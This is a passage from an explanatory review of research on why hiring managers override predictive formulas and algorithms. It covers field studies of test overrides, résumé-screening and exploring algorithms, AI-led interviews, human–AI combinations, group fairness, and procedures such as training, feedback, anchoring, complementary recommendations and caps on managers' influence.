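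*The Gargantuan Gap*, a doctoral dissertation by Eichenauer (2024), reports a similar result for hiring managers who rated a structured interview or a computerised assessment. They were more willing to use the procedure, and believed that it predicted performance better, when it gave them slightly more autonomy. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people who had been able to adjust the model rated its accuracy more highly relative to their own. Doubts about a formula's accuracy may therefore partly result from having no influence over it. If so, some of the respondents who told Neumann and colleagues that formulas do not give better decisions might change their minds once they had a little influence.

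### Fear of looking replaceable

Managers may also worry about what other people will conclude if they rely on a formula. If a standardised procedure seems to have produced a good hire, observers may credit the procedure instead of the manager. *Threat of Technological Unemployment* (Nolan, Carter and Dalal, 2016) examined this using attribution theory, which concerns how people explain the causes of events. According to Neumann and colleagues, using standardised practices made decision-makers more concerned about how others would see them, which increased their fear of losing professional status, and that fear made them less willing to use the practices.

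The other evidence for this fear is mixed. In the Groningen hiring experiment, people with the prescribed algorithm expected to look less responsible for the decision, but were not clearly more afraid of being replaced. Only 3% of respondents in the better of the two surveys said that formulas lowered their status, though people may be reluctant to admit such a worry. In both surveys, about a quarter gave as a reason that colleagues or superiors would not accept a formula, and the worry about status or replacement may be part of what they meant.

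A small private adjustment may not be enough for a manager with this fear, because nobody else would see it. A manager who designs the formula can take credit for it, even though their overall impression of each applicant then has no weight.

### Confidence in one's own judgement

A manager who overestimates their own accuracy has a reason to want a large share of the weight, unlike one who only wants a say. A manager who believes they are as accurate as the algorithm will think an equal split is best. In the earlier worked example, an equal split lowers validity, although the manager would expect it to raise validity.

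*Overconfidence in personnel selection* (Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid, 2016) reports two studies in which people responsible for hiring predicted candidates' job performance. According to Scientific American, they saw pairs of profiles based on real airline employees and tried to pick the better one. Everyone saw scores on tests of intelligence and conscientiousness, and some also saw scores from an unstructured interview, one without a fixed set of questions. Those who saw interview scores were more overconfident, meaning that their certainty exceeded their accuracy by a wider margin.

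Managers can be overconfident about hiring choices without being very sure of them. Even the prescribed formula in the Groningen hiring experiment would pick the better of two random applicants only 62% of the time. A manager who followed it exactly but was on average 75% sure of each choice would be overconfident by 13 percentage points. An interview score makes a profile feel more complete, and managers may take that feeling as a sign that they are more likely to be right.

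Participants in these studies had not conducted the interviews themselves. Doing so may increase overconfidence further. In three later laboratory studies co-authored by Kausel and summarised in RandM Lab's *New publication on interviewer overconfidence*, interviewers rated their own questions as more valid than other people rated them. Putting more effort into the questions made them seem more valid without making them better. A manager who has prepared carefully for an interview may therefore want to give it more weight for reasons unrelated to how well it predicts.

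Highhouse (2008), in *Stubborn reliance on intuition and subjectivity in employee selection*, traces the resistance to two broader beliefs. The first, according to his abstract (reprinted in Decision Science News' *If you make hiring or admissions decisions, read this*), is that near-perfect prediction of job performance is possible in principle. Anyone who believes this will see a formula's errors as defects, even though some error is unavoidable. The second, which Highhouse calls a myth of expertise, is that people become better at predicting behaviour through experience. As a result, experienced managers rely too much on intuition and avoid decision aids that might undermine their credibility.

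In earlier research by Dietvorst and colleagues, people tolerated an algorithm's small mistakes less than a person's larger ones, which fits the first belief. But some practitioners reject formulas for nearly the opposite reason. Neumann and colleagues also held focus groups with 21 members of the Dutch psychologists' association, and some participants, who knew that selection is uncertain, objected that algorithms, and cutoff scores in particular, create an illusion of certainty.

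People may well believe that experience improves prediction, but they seem to believe it early in their careers as well as late. If managers came to trust their intuition more over the years, the most experienced should use formulas least, but in the first survey experience made hardly any difference. In both surveys, the most important predictors of using formulas were reading academic research and holding an assessment licence. Neumann and colleagues also describe a 2011 study by Lodato, Highhouse and Brooks, in which HR professionals who generally liked to decide by feeling had a much stronger preference for holistic prediction. Those with more years in the job had a slightly weaker preference for it.

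### Reasons that are not errors

Some managers have good reasons to keep control even if they know exactly how accurate their predictions are. A manager usually has to work with the person hired and may have to answer to superiors if the choice turns out badly, so it is reasonable to want some power over the decision. Some survey respondents called using their own judgement a professional duty, and they may have meant the same thing. Responsibility justifies wanting to be able to question or stop a particular decision. But it does not make the manager's predictions more accurate, so it is a poor argument for giving the manager's judgement a high weight across all applicants.

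Managers may also know what their team needs. A formula fitted to supervisors' ratings predicts how well each applicant will perform individually. If a team already has three good negotiators and nobody who can analyse data, the manager may sensibly prefer an analyst with a slightly lower predicted rating. In lens model studies, people rarely add valid knowledge beyond a weighted sum, but these studies test how well people predict a given outcome, and this manager is aiming at a different one. However, "the team needs someone like this" can also be an excuse for hiring someone the manager likes. In the first survey, 15% of those who did not always use a formula said they selected on criteria that are hard to make explicit, and the questionnaire gave personal liking and acquaintance as examples.

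Finally, a manager may have no evidence that the tool works. Algorithm aversion means avoiding an algorithm that predicts better than the person does, and participants in the experiments knew how accurate the model had been. Managers who receive a score from a screening tool often do not. One focus-group participant said that an organisation may fill a given position only once or twice a year, which makes it hard to design a rule for that position, and that someone would also have to check whether it works.

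The best weight for a manager's own judgement is much higher if the algorithm is worse than its supplier claims. In the earlier worked example, lowering the algorithm's validity from .44 to .20 would raise the best weight from .17 to .75. A manager who kept to .17 would then get a validity of .23, compared with .29 at a weight of .75. Neither the manager nor the employer can tell which weight is closer to right until someone has compared the algorithm's predictions with how the people hired later performed.

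## When human judgement adds information and when it adds error

The clearest case for overruling a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared formulas with expert judgement in the 1950s. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who then learns that he has just broken his leg would be right to ignore the formula.

Suppose a delivery company's formula, based on test scores and work history, ranks an applicant first of 50 for a driving job. The manager then learns that a court has banned the applicant from driving for a year. The formula does not include driving bans, because hardly anyone in the records used to build it had one. For this applicant, the manager's judgement should get a weight of 1, even if the best constant weight across all applicants is .17.

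The manager can verify the ban, and anyone would draw the same conclusion from it. Most of the things that tempt managers to overrule a formula are less clear-cut. A hesitant answer in an interview or a gap in a work history may mean something or nothing, and a manager who treats each one as a decisive reason to overrule the formula can do more harm than good.

Suppose the formula recommends 400 applicants over several years, and two of them have a problem as serious as a driving ban. The manager rejects both, but also rejects 38 others for reasons that only seem as serious. If each of the two would have performed three standard deviations worse than their replacement, rejecting them gains the company 6 standard deviations of performance in total. If the other 38 would have performed on average 0.3 standard deviations better than their replacements, rejecting them loses the company 11.4.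 The manager would have come out ahead with fewer than 20 mistaken rejections.

Employers can also write rules for known exceptions that the model misses, for instance by checking every applicant's driving licence. Managers then need discretion only for facts that nobody anticipated.

### Why a manager and an algorithm disagree

A manager may rate an applicant above the algorithm's prediction because a former colleague has described how well the applicant ran a struggling depot, which is valid information the algorithm lacks. The manager may instead have given the interview more weight than usual that day, which is inconsistent use of information the algorithm also has. Or the manager may prefer the applicant for reasons unrelated to performance. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) cites a case study of elite professional services firms in which shared leisure activities were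 among the most important factors in who got hired.

The earlier account of private information split the manager's departure from the algorithm into a justified change, u, and noise, n. Preferences add a third part, b, so the manager's prediction is A + u + n + b. If the three parts vary independently around 0, the best constant own weight is

var(u) / [var(u) + var(n) + var(b)]

When all three parts vary equally, the best weight is .33, compared with .50 if the manager has no such preferences.

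An employer can to some extent separate the noise, stable preferences and valid information in a manager's ratings, even though the manager may not be able to. If the manager rates the same file twice, some months apart, noise will make the ratings differ, because a stable preference would affect both in the same way. Separating a stable preference from valid information is harder, because the employer also needs to know how the people who were rated performed.

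### What happened when managers overrode a job test

Hoffman and colleagues (2018) examined this with records from a company that sells a job test. Its clients included 15 firms hiring for the same low-skilled service job. The researchers do not name the job but compare it to data entry, grading standardised tests and call-centre work.

Applicants completed an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and reactions to job scenarios. An algorithm converted the answers into a score of green (48% of applicants), yellow (32%) or red (20%). The firms encouraged their HR managers to take the colour into account but let them hire whomever they preferred. The records cover nearly 266,000 hires, two-thirds of them made before the firms introduced the test. For the period with the test, they cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

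The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Among workers who had left, the median stay was 99 days, although every firm paid for training that often took several weeks. Greens stayed 12 days longer than yellows, who stayed 18 days longer than reds. The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so the researchers could compare locations with and without it. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it.

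To measure how often managers overrode the test, Hoffman and colleagues grouped applicants by manager, location and month. They counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. They then divided the total by the most exceptions the manager could have made.

Suppose a manager has 10 green, 5 yellow and 5 red applicants and hires two greens, one yellow and one red. The manager hires the yellow over 8 greens, and the red over 8 greens and 4 yellows, which makes 20 exceptions. The maximum is 60, from hiring four reds over 15 applicants each, so the exception rate is 20 / 60, or 33%. Dividing by the maximum adjusts for the applicant pool, because a manager with few greens to choose from will hire more yellows and reds whatever they think of the test.

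The average exception rate was 22%. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants and similar numbers of jobs to fill, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. Hoffman and colleagues calculate that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers all had low exception rates (the 10th percentile) than at one whose managers all had high rates (the 90th percentile).

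The test was also less useful where managers often overrode it. It lengthened job tenure by about a quarter at locations with an average override rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

### What the exceptions reveal about private information

Managers may make more exceptions than their colleagues because they know more about their applicants, or because they are biased or mistaken. The managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that bias or error must explain at least some of the exceptions, since better knowledge alone would have led to better hires.

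The result compares managers who made many exceptions with those who made few, so it cannot show that a firm would do best with none. Managers may still have had useful private information, and some of their exceptions may have been excellent.

The records do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green applicant had turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

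A more direct test compares applicants whom a manager passed over one month but hired later with the applicants chosen ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen first, but that difference is too uncertain to count for much. The evidence on reds is stronger. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds chosen first, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. However, the test includes only passed-over applicants who were eventually hired, and they may have been better than those who never were.

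Length of stay is a sensible measure for these firms because many workers left soon after expensive training. A manager might still reasonably choose someone who will work faster but leave earlier. Hoffman and colleagues checked for this among 62,427 workers at six firms that recorded output per hour. When the exception rate was one standard deviation higher, output was 2.3% of a standard deviation lower, which is compatible with no difference. The data rule out all but a tiny gain in output, so managers do not seem to have been trading long stays for productivity.

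The test hardly predicted output, which was similar for greens, yellows and reds. The study is therefore much better evidence about judging who will stay than who will work well. The workers also did one simple task on their own, and the HR managers generally did not supervise them afterwards. Hoffman and colleagues accept that a manager's private information may be worth more in skilled jobs or in teams.

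### The outcomes nobody observes

Employers can learn which hires were mistakes but rarely which rejections were, because nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Managers who override an algorithm to reject people can therefore do so for years without seeing a mistake.

Missing outcomes also distort comparisons among the people who were hired. In the earlier example, the manager's predictions have a validity of .28 and the algorithm's .44, with an overlap of .50. If the employer hires 10% of applicants and calculates both validities from the hires alone, the results depend on who chose them.

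| People included in the calculation | Manager's validity | Algorithm's validity |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | .28 | .44 |
| The 10% with the manager's highest ratings | .12 | .38 |
| The 10% with the algorithm's highest predictions | .12 | .20 |

Whichever method selects the hires seems much less valid afterwards, because it predicted similarly high performance for all of them. An employer who let managers choose would conclude that the algorithm was three times as valid as the managers' judgement, when it is actually about 1.6 times as valid. If the algorithm chose instead, its validity would appear to fall by more than half.

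### Screening résumés at a Fortune 500 firm

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) faced this problem in *Hiring as Exploration* when they compared recruiters with algorithms at a large American company. They used 88,666 applications from 2016 to 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

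The researchers built two algorithms from the 2016–2017 records and tested them on later applications. One was a supervised-learning model, which used past cases to predict which applicants were most likely to be hired if interviewed. The other, an exploring model, started from the same prediction but added a bonus for applicants with unusual characteristics. The records contained little evidence about such applicants, so the company learns more about who does well by interviewing them. Neither model made real decisions, so the study estimates what would have happened if they had.

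Li and colleagues had no hiring outcomes for applicants whom an algorithm would have selected for an interview but the recruiters did not. They dealt with this in three ways, each relying on different assumptions.

The first comparison covered only applicants who got an interview. Among them, the algorithms' scores predicted who would be hired, while a score representing the recruiters' preferences did not. When the supervised-learning model and the recruiters' score favoured different people, the company hired 17% to 20% of the model's choices and 5% to 8% of the recruiters'. This comparison is unfair to the recruiters because they had already rejected the applicants they liked least (see the table above).

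The second method accounted for applicants who weren't interviewed by giving some interviewees more weight. For example, if recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants with a certain background and the algorithm would have interviewed them all, each interviewee represents 20 applicants. On this estimate, the company would have hired 32% of the people the supervised-learning model chose to interview and 27% of those the exploring model chose, compared with 10% of those the recruiters chose.

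The weighting works only if interviewees were no better, in ways the data don't record, than similar applicants who weren't interviewed. This is plausible because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the algorithms did not use. The researchers could also test it, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot quality that the data don't record, the stricter ones should have ended up with better interviewees, but they did not.

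For their third method, Li and colleagues looked at applicants who were interviewed only because they had a lenient recruiter. Those with high algorithm scores were more likely to be hired than those with low scores, so following either algorithm in borderline cases would have improved the recruiters' choices.

Together, the three methods give strong evidence that the recruiters added little or no information at this stage. The algorithms beat them with only modest accuracy. The initial supervised-learning model ranked a hired interviewee above one who was not hired 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

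But being hired is an imperfect measure of job performance, because it also depends on the judgement of the employees who conducted the later interviews and on whether the applicant accepted the offer. The algorithms were trained to predict hiring, while the recruiters may have been aiming at something else. Models trained to predict offers gave similar results, so acceptance alone does not explain the difference. Job performance is the better test, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. The few hires with such data provide weak evidence that the recruiters' preferences tended to go with worse ratings and fewer promotions, while higher scores from the algorithms mostly went with better outcomes.

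The study also provides little evidence about managers who interview applicants themselves. A recruiter who reads the same résumé as the algorithm has almost no chance of finding a fact that the algorithm missed and that should overturn its prediction.

### Field experiments with algorithms and AI interviews

If an employer assigns applicants at random to two hiring methods, the missing outcomes for rejected applicants matter much less. The two methods choose from equivalent groups, so the employer can directly compare how the people they hire perform.

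Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler ran a field experiment of this kind with microfinance loan officers. According to *Improving AI Hiring*, a summary of their paper, they trained an algorithm to predict whether an employee would qualify for a bonus within a year. It was right in 65.1% of cases using the firm's demographic data, and in 69.7% when they added applicants' answers about traits such as patience and willingness to take risks. Hiring by algorithm was marginally more efficient than hiring by managers. Employees chosen by the algorithm were significantly more likely to get a bonus, but only among those still employed when the firm decided on bonuses. This restriction weakens the comparison, because the hiring method may also have affected who stayed.

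Other recent experiments have changed who collects the information and left the decision to people. The largest is by Jabarian and Henkel. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, reports that the firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned to a human or an AI interviewer without a choice. Human recruiters evaluated the applicants and made the hiring decisions in both groups. AI-led interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention.

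*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) describes two field experiments on a recruitment platform where a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, conducted structured interviews. In one, recruiters considered the same candidates with or without a report on the AI interview. In the other, the AI interview became a requirement in a live hiring process. Shortlisted candidates then had a final interview with a person who did not know how they had been shortlisted. The pass rate was higher for those shortlisted with the AI's information, by 17.5 percentage points in one estimate and 20 in the other.

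Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 1 to 34 points for the smaller and −3 to 43 for the larger. The information helped most with junior candidates, whose résumés give recruiters less evidence. Some applicants dropped out when faced with the extra interview, and this seemed to depend more on how keenly they were looking for a job than on how well they would have done.

In both interview studies, the AI provided new information and people decided how to combine it. The results suggest that AI can improve hiring even when managers keep the final decision, but neither study tested whether a formula would have used the same interviews better. Passing another interview also does not show how well someone performs at work.

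### Combinations against the better of the two

Research outside hiring gives some idea of what to expect when people make decisions with an AI's help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which reported how well people, the AI and the two together performed.

| Comparison | Average difference, in standard deviations |
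|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for choices between set options | −0.27 |

On average, the combination did better than people working alone but worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better. Vaccaro and colleagues report averages, not how many combinations did better, and the results varied enormously between experiments. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because they used the same results to identify the better of the two, whose score will sometimes have been raised by luck.

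How well people and an AI did together depended most on whether the people were better than the AI to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. The people judging hotel reviews were right less often and were probably also worse at recognising when to rely on their own judgement.

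Hiring with a good formula is more like the hotel review example than the bird example, because it involves choosing between set options, which the formula usually does better than people. The Groningen hiring experiment fits this pattern. When people adjusted the formula's predictions, the results were more valid than holistic predictions but less valid than the formula's own.

In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the averages are weak evidence about combining the two with a fixed weight. Most experiments also measured only average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it may be worth including people who slightly lower average accuracy if they prevent rare but very serious errors. An employer who relies on this broken-leg argument should check that its managers do catch such errors.

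### Group fairness is a separate question

A more accurate procedure can select fewer people from some groups than a less accurate one does. The two algorithms in the study by Li and colleagues had similar hiring yields but very different effects on Black and Hispanic applicants, who made up about 13% of the pool.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Their chance of an interview relative to other applicants | Women |
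|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | about 0.7 | 34% |
| Supervised-learning model | 4.2% | about 0.3 | 41% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | about 2.1 | 38% |

The third column shows the interview rate of Black and Hispanic applicants divided by that of all other applicants, so 1 means equal rates. The supervised-learning model had roughly three times the recruiters' hiring yield, but less than half their share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. The exploring model improved on the recruiters in both yield and share, but it selected other applicants at less than half the rate of Black and Hispanic applicants. Some employers would welcome that difference, and others would see it as a new imbalance.

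Part of the exploring model's effect came from using race, ethnicity and gender directly, so the company could not have decided whether to include them based on accuracy alone. Without them, the share of Black and Hispanic candidates among those the model selected for interview fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and its hiring yield fell slightly.

Nor does averaging a person's predictions with an algorithm's necessarily reduce a gap between groups. Let dH and dA be the gaps in average predictions between two groups, in standard deviations, for the person and the algorithm. The gap in the mix is

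[w·dH + (1 − w)·dA] / √[w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)·rHA]

Averaging the human's and the model's predictions cancels some of the random differences between individuals but leaves any gap between groups that the two predictions share. The formula for the gap in the average has the same denominator as the formula for its validity. If each prediction has a gap of 0.30 standard deviations and the two correlate at .50, their equally weighted average has a gap of about 0.35. At a cutoff that 10% of the higher-scoring group pass, the lower-scoring group's pass rate is 57% of the higher-scoring group's with either prediction alone and 52% with the average.

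*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) found a more encouraging result when people and an algorithm worked one after the other. The study covers 58,765 jobs over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable candidates. Since 2023, they have first seen 100 candidates recommended by an AI model, whom they can consider or skip. The recruiters can't see candidates' names, photos or gender.

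Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. If recruiters had contacted only the AI's top recommendations, the ratio would have been .70. It was .81 when recruiters skipped the recommendations and searched themselves, and .85 when they looked at the recommendations first. In this last group, the ratio was .79 among the recommended candidates they contacted and .88 among those they later found by searching.

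The recruiters clearly chose a more balanced set of people than the AI's top recommendations, but it is much less clear that the recruiters and the AI together were fairer than the recruiters alone. The two ratios, .854 and .813, differ by .041. Kaya and Bogers give the difference as .063 and call it significant, but that is the gap for the later searches only.

Recruiters also decided for each job whether to look at the recommendations, based partly on its industry and how difficult it seemed. The ratio varied widely between occupations, from .37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care, so a different mix of jobs could easily produce a gap of .041. There is some evidence of this in the AI's top recommendations, which had a ratio of .710 in the jobs where recruiters looked at them and .699 across all jobs, implying about .68 where recruiters skipped them. The AI's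 lists therefore differed by about .03 before any recruiter had influenced them.

Jobindex does not know which candidates were eventually hired, so the study cannot compare the accuracy of the three methods. The nearest substitute is the share of contacted candidates who replied positively, which was almost unrelated to the gender ratio of the lists (a correlation of .07). However, a candidate's interest in a job is poor evidence of how well they would do it.

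## Procedures that change how much weight people keep

Managers who have the final say over a good formula's predictions usually give their own judgement more weight than its accuracy justifies. An employer can try to persuade them to give it less weight, change what they see before they decide, or adopt a rule that limits their influence. Several experiments have tested the first two approaches, but the evidence for binding rules is mostly indirect.

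### Training and bonuses

People may depart from a formula because nobody has told them that departures usually make predictions worse. In *Education Increases Decision-Rule Use*, Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2021) tested a ten-minute video that explained this. The 171 participants, about two-thirds of them students, predicted the first-year grades of 20 real applicants to a Dutch psychology degree, and of 20 more a month later. For each applicant they saw school grades, an admission test score, a personal statement and a formula's prediction based on the grades and test score. The formula had a validity of about .50, and participants could follow or ignore it. After each prediction they learned the applicant's actual grade.

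| On a ten-point grade scale | Saw the video (76 people) | Did not (95 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the formula, same day | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Average distance from the formula, a month later | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Average error, same day | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Average error, a month later | 0.81 | 0.83 |

If the two groups would have made similar predictions without the formula, the video reduced the weight people kept for their own judgement by about a quarter on the day and about a sixth a month later. These estimates use the same calculation as for Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments on adjustable models. The best weight to keep was close to zero, because the personal statement, the only information the formula left out, added nothing to its accuracy.

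The benefit for accuracy had practically disappeared after a month, but the trained participants stayed as close to the formula as they had been a month earlier. The untrained participants had moved closer to it, and Neumann and colleagues could not explain why, since neither group seemed to learn from the grades they saw during a session. With only two sessions, the experiment cannot show how quickly the benefit faded. In every group, the participants' predictions were less valid than the formula's.

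Some participants could also earn up to €5 for accurate predictions. In earlier research, such bonuses led people to try harder, add more of their own judgement and predict worse. In this study, people offered a bonus stayed slightly closer to the formula but were no more accurate.

The experiment probably exaggerates the video's effect a little. Only people who had watched it were asked the two attention questions, so the nine people excluded for wrong answers must have come from the trained groups. Experienced managers may also be harder to persuade than students. An employer who tries such training should measure how far managers depart from the formula instead of asking them, because participants' own reports of using it correlated only moderately with their actual use (.40 and .48).

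### Feedback on one's own accuracy

A manager who hears that formulas beat most people may still think they are an exception. In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) showed people their own results. In their online experiment, 754 people in the United States played managers. The "workers" were other participants who had solved two kinds of puzzle and then a job task that mixed both.

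Each manager studied the results of 20 workers, then made 20 hiring choices between pairs of workers with similar puzzle scores. A choice was right if the chosen worker had done better in the job task. Managers guessed how many of their choices were right, then decided whether to keep their choices or let an algorithm choose instead. One randomly drawn choice determined whether they earned £2. Managers could therefore give their own judgement a weight of only 1 or 0.

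The algorithm was right in 67% of its choices and the managers in 56%. Even so, only 34% of managers handed their choices over to the algorithm when they had no further information. The share was 50% among managers who first learned how many of their 20 choices were right and whether they had overestimated themselves. Showing managers the algorithm's formula made no difference (32%).

Overconfidence, which Dargnies and colleagues give as the reason for the effect of feedback, seems to be only part of the explanation. On average, managers thought they had made 11.5 right choices out of 20 and had made 11.2. According to the researchers' regression, feedback raised delegation by about 13 percentage points even among managers whose guess had been exactly right, and by about 23 points among those who had overestimated themselves by three choices. A definite score of 11 may be harder to ignore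 than a vague sense of having done about that well.

The gain in accuracy was modest. If delegation were unrelated to skill, the average success rate would rise from 59.7% to 61.4%, compared with 67% if everyone delegated. The actual gain was probably somewhat larger, because the increase in delegation came from managers who were better off delegating. About half of the managers who received feedback still made the wrong decision about delegating, judging by their own results and the algorithm's.

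Real employers would find it hard to give such clear feedback. The researchers knew how both workers in every pair had performed, but a firm sees only how the people it hired perform. Twenty choices are also very few. A manager who is right 56% of the time on average will often get between 9 and 13 of them right, and one who gets lucky may learn to trust their judgement more.

### Showing a valid prediction first

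People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring and usually treat it as a bias. In a University of Minnesota dissertation, *Debias Human Judgment with a Common Decision Bias*, Shu (2018) examined whether anchoring could improve hiring decisions if the number was a valid prediction.

Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 40 real employees' scores on five personality traits and rated how likely each employee was to behave in ways that harm the employer. They knew which trait predicted this best. Most participants first saw a prediction, said whether it was too high, too low or about right, and then gave their own rating from 0 to 100. The prediction was always an equally weighted combination of the five scores, but Shu told some participants that it came from a formula, others from an expert,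 and others from a statistical model of an expert's judgements.

The 1,045 people who saw a prediction gave ratings that were on average 10.1 points away from it, compared with 17.5 points for the 189 people who saw none. By the same calculation, those who saw the prediction kept a weight of about .58 on their own judgement (10.1 / 17.5). Their ratings were equally close to the prediction whatever its stated source. People with more hiring experience gave ratings that were slightly further from the prediction and slightly less accurate.

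Average validity was .41 with a prediction and .38 without one. Even this small gain is doubtful, because Shu excluded 144 people whose ratings did not match their own answers about whether the prediction was too high or too low. People who saw no prediction never answered that question, so careless participants could remain in their group. If the 144 had an average validity of .16, which is plausible for careless ratings, including them would remove the whole difference.

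A better prediction was also available. The one shown gave every trait the same weight, so it made no use of what participants knew about the traits, and 64% of those who saw it predicted more accurately than it did. Among these people, those who departed further from it tended to be more accurate, while among the rest, those who departed further tended to be less accurate. An employer who shows a mediocre prediction first may therefore help weak judges but hold back good ones.

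### Recommendations designed around what the person knows

All the procedures so far are meant to move people closer to the algorithm in general. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) instead examines which recommendations would improve people's decisions, given what they would decide alone and when they follow advice.

Suppose an algorithm places 100 applicants in the same category, and 66 of them would do well in the job. An algorithm that only predicts performance would recommend hiring them all. Without advice, managers would hire 60, of whom 50 would do well, and reject 40, of whom 16 would do well. A recommendation to hire can change only the 40 rejections, and 24 of those were right. If managers follow the recommendation as often when they were right as when they were wrong, it does more harm than good, assuming that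 both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A recommendation to reject would do even more harm, because it could change only the 60 hires, and 50 of those were right, so the algorithm should make no recommendation for this category.

More generally, the value of a set of recommendations is the value of the decisions people would make on their own, plus the gains and minus the losses from the decisions the recommendations change. An algorithm can predict well and still add little if its advice mostly changes decisions that were already right.

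McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants. Each made 25 decisions about invented applicants, who were either good or bad. Participants could earn $2 if one of their decisions, drawn at random, was right. They saw only each applicant's role, which was engineering, sales or communications, while the algorithm used only a personality type, from A to E. Participants knew that all of the engineers, 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants were good. A person using only the role could be right at most 76% of the time, as could an algorithm using only the type.

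| Recommendations | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Right decisions | Departures from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | reject | hire | hire | hire | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Triage | reject | no advice | hire | hire | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | reject | hire | hire | reject | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary triage | reject | no advice | hire | reject | 80.1% | 28.2% |

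The predictive algorithm recommended hiring type E applicants because at least half of them were good. That was true only if engineers were counted, and participants needed no help with engineers. Most type E applicants for sales and communications were bad. The complementary algorithm therefore excluded engineers from its calculation and recommended rejecting type E, which left participants to overrule it for engineers. They mostly did, and were right 81.6% of the time, more than either a person or an algorithm could achieve alone. The two triage versions gave no advice where participants' own knowledge of the role seemed good enough.

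Participants departed from the complementary advice more often than from the predictive advice, but they made better decisions with it. An employer who chose between the two tools by how often managers followed them would have picked the one that led to worse decisions.

The design depends on people knowing when to overrule it, so someone who followed every complementary recommendation would have rejected good engineers. McLaughlin and Spiess had screened out people who did not understand how the role and type determined an applicant's quality, but 376 of the 961 participants who received advice still answered at least one question about their algorithm wrongly. The differences between the algorithms were larger among those who answered every question correctly and mostly insignificant among the rest. Recruiters who follow wrong advice as readily as those in the French résumé experiment might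 do worse with such a tool than with a purely predictive one.

The researchers also knew exactly what participants knew about each role. An employer would have to use past decisions to learn where its managers make mistakes, which is difficult when nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed. It could instead assign different sets of recommendations at random and compare how the resulting hires perform. This requires many hires, and the employer can work out the best combination of recommendations from the comparison only if managers respond to a given recommendation the same way in every set.

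Making a tool less accurate is another way to keep people engaged. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. The more experienced recruiters drove this effect. But an employer who chooses a weaker tool gives up accuracy on every applicant, which the recruiters' extra attention has to make up for.

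### A cap, a fixed weight or a rating recorded first

An employer can also limit the manager's influence directly. It could cap how far the manager may change the algorithm's prediction, give the manager's rating a fixed weight based on that manager's past accuracy, or require the manager to record a holistic rating before seeing the algorithm's score. None of the experiments described so far measured how accurate any of these rules is in hiring, though others may have.

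For applicant 5 in the invented example, the algorithm's prediction is 4.25 and the manager's rating is 2.5.

| Rule | What the manager does | Applicant 5's final score | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 0.2 points | Sees 4.25 and lowers it as far as the rule allows | 4.05 | Tested on test scores and other predictions, inferred for hiring | No room for serious exceptions |
| Fixed own weight of .20 | Enters 2.5, and the formula does the rest | 3.9 | Inferred from the validities of people and formulas | Years of performance data |
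| Rating recorded first | Records 2.5, sees 4.25 and then decides | 3.2, if the manager moves 40% of the way | Order tested in hiring for its effect on users' feelings, accuracy inferred | Time spent on every applicant |

With the cap or the fixed weight, applicant 5 still ranks first. If the manager records a rating for every applicant and then moves each rating 40% of the way to the algorithm's prediction, applicant 2 gets the job with a score of 3.4. Recording the rating first does not in itself limit the manager's influence.

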